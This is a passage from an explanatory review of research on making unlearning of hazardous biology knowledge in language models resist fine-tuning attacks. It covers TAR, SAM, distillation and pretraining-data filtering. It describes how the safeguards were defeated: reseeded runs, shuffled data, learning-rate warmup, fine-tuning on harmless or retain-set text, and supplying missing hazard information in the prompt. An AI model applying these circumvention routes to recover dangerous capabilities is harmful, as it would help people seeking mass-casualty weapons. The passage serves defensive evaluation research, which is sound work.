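With the two techniques combined, accuracy on biology after the attack was close to guessing, and general ability barely declined. This is much better than the result Deeb and Roger got with older methods. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone made little difference, but adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by another 3 to 6 points. The held-out fifth of the questions is a small sample, so a difference of that size may be partly due to chance.

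In one control experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed either random components or ones with middling variance, instead of the dominant ones. After the attack, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was about 37%, much the same as with CIR alone. This supports their explanation that the benefit comes from avoiding the dominant components.

Without a reference model, a score near 25% is the best available sign that the knowledge has been removed. It is good evidence that the removal withstands the kind of attack tested. It is less certain that the removal would withstand other optimisers, longer training or attackers who know about the method. A defence that trains directly against attackers shows why this uncertainty matters.

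### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which also did little to protect image classifiers. Its aim is to find weights from which fine-tuning can't easily recover the forgotten knowledge. It works in these steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method. For hazardous knowledge, this method resembles RMU.
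2. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
4. Adjust the real model's weights so that the same attack would leave the copy less capable, while preserving performance on retained text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with different simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

If $A(w)$ is the set of weights after a simulated attack $A$ on weights $w$, the training minimises

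$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(w))\big] + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed. The choice of this loss proved important. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the copy's error on hazardous text. The model then learned to produce a huge error in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights affects the result of a whole attack would take too much computation, so TAR uses an approximation.

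The tests of TAR used an eight-billion-parameter Llama and 28 fine-tuning attacks, most running for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The original model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. TAR reduced this to 24.0%, and the attacks raised it to an average of 31.3%. RMU's average after the same attacks was 57.7%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous material from 67.3% to 54.9%.

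Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of the 28 attacks defeated TAR. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. It is popular for adapting large models because it needs less memory, so it would be an obvious choice for an attacker. An attacker needs only one attack that works, but an average can hide the few that do. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two brought it to 65%, the average would still be below 31%.

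Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Fan and others applied to unlearning in 2025, uses a simpler form of rehearsal. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance $r$ of them:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert d \rVert \le r} L(w + d)$$

where $d$ is a change to the weights. The hope is that a model will stay ignorant after any small change to its weights, including the first steps of an attack. This doesn't protect it once the attacker moves the weights further. Xiao and colleagues found that SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but not consistently and often at the expense of general ability.

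### How the tests overstated durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests of TAR and RepNoise, a similar method that pushes activations on harmful requests towards random noise. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind both methods were meant to resist, and mostly made small changes to the original tests.

The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to run three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds. Originally, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised biology accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the best of five exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the Llama model's score before unlearning. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate for a single run, but they were misleading about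 the risk because an attacker can try as many seeds as he likes and keep the best model.

RepNoise had a similar weakness. The original test always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs at two of the three learning rates made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

Both research teams had written their own training programs. Using a standard one from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and tools, also made the attacks more consistent and generally more successful.

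When a model protected with TAR was fine-tuned, the first steps produced extremely large gradients, which changed the weights so much that the model was damaged. Qi and colleagues stabilised the training in a common way, by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, instead of 30 or none, and then slowly lowering it. The attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy in nearly every run. TAR's resistance may therefore have depended largely on making the attacker's training unstable, a problem that an attacker can correct without any hazardous knowledge.

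Even before any attack, the score for the first version of the TAR model was unreliable. Accuracy was near 25% with WMDP's usual prompt, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the format that Llama's chat models expect and had people or GPT-4o read the answers. A second version fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

When Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the second version on the retain set alone, which excludes the knowledge TAR was supposed to remove, accuracy on the biology questions largely returned. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour that RepNoise had suppressed. By the standard of a relearning test, both methods had hidden information without removing it from the weights.

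These results show that a long list of attacks may be less varied than it looks, because many of TAR's 28 differed only in their settings. They don't rule out that training against simulated attacks could work. Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which attackers a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to a security rating that certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

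Xiao and colleagues' method and FRP weren't independently tested in this way in the experiments described here. Their results are more encouraging than TAR's, particularly because Chen and colleagues themselves varied the attack's optimiser, learning rate, data and length. But TAR's results were also encouraging until another team repeated the experiments.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

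*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with an ordinary unlearned model and distils it, which means training a student model with a different set of weights to reproduce its outputs. If those outputs no longer show the hazardous knowledge, the student has little opportunity to learn it.

The simplest version uses a student with random weights. This made relearning considerably harder, but training a language model from random weights takes a great deal of computation. A cheaper version has three steps:

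1. Unlearn the material with a standard method, which produces the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy by perturbing its weights with noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once. The setting α controls the amount of damage. More damage makes relearning harder but takes more distillation steps to repair. In a language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the damage, and α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. In an arithmetic experiment, α had to reach about 0.55 for a meaningful improvement.

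Weight Distortion, which protected image classifiers, works similarly but repairs the network by training it on the correct labels for the retain set instead of a teacher's outputs. In both methods, the noise destroys some of the hidden information, and the repair stage restores only what its training signal contains.

Distillation is better suited to turning good suppression into removal than to fixing poor suppression in the teacher, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its most likely answer. If the teacher still gives an answer it was meant to forget a small but unusual probability, which repeated sampling can expose, the student could learn that answer.

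The computation is also hard to avoid, because a heavily damaged student may need a full pass over the pretraining data, which would be enormously expensive for a leading model. But a developer can increase resistance gradually by using more computation, without first having to find every hazardous document in that data.

### Filtering the training data

Developers who are about to train a new model can instead leave hazardous texts out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data without texts related to biological threats. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens, mainly from the web, and then on 50 billion that included more instructional and specialised text.

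Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would take a lot of computation, so the filter worked in two stages. The first stage searched for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which O'Brien and colleagues had used another language model to extract from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest and discarded those it classified as too close to the hazardous subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

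O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter discarded every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. To keep the amount of scientific text similar, they replaced discarded documents with others that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had approved.

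The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as Circuit Breakers, with or without an added form of adversarial training.

By contrast, ten harmless texts restored most of what Zephyr had lost to RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. The models and attacks differ, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio, but collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of hazardous text is harder than finding ten texts on ordinary biology. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since the larger attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

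The filtered models could also serve as the reference that relearning tests on WMDP have lacked. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models and suggest using them to study unlearning. A tester could unlearn biology from the unfiltered model, then compare how fast that model and the filtered one learn the material. The filtered model is an imperfect reference because a blocklist can miss relevant documents and remove harmless ones.

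Filtering also requires a developer to decide what to exclude before training, and correcting a mistake may mean training again. Filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. The lack of damage to unrelated abilities doesn't show how much ordinary virology or microbiology a filtered model loses, which would matter to a biologist using it.

The benefit is greatest for developers who publish their weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite warnings that leading companies gave in 2025 about biological or other mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or produce such weapons, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The warnings concern possible risks and are not evidence of whether either company filtered or unlearned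 hazardous knowledge. Open models at the time trailed closed ones by an estimated six to twelve months, so they could soon pose similar risks.

Filtering doesn't prevent ununlearning, which Shumailov and colleagues had described using only illustrations. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use dangerous information in a prompt, as they might if a search tool retrieved it. Circuit Breakers offered some protection because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more attacks than either did alone. But none of the defences the team tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the missing information in the prompt.
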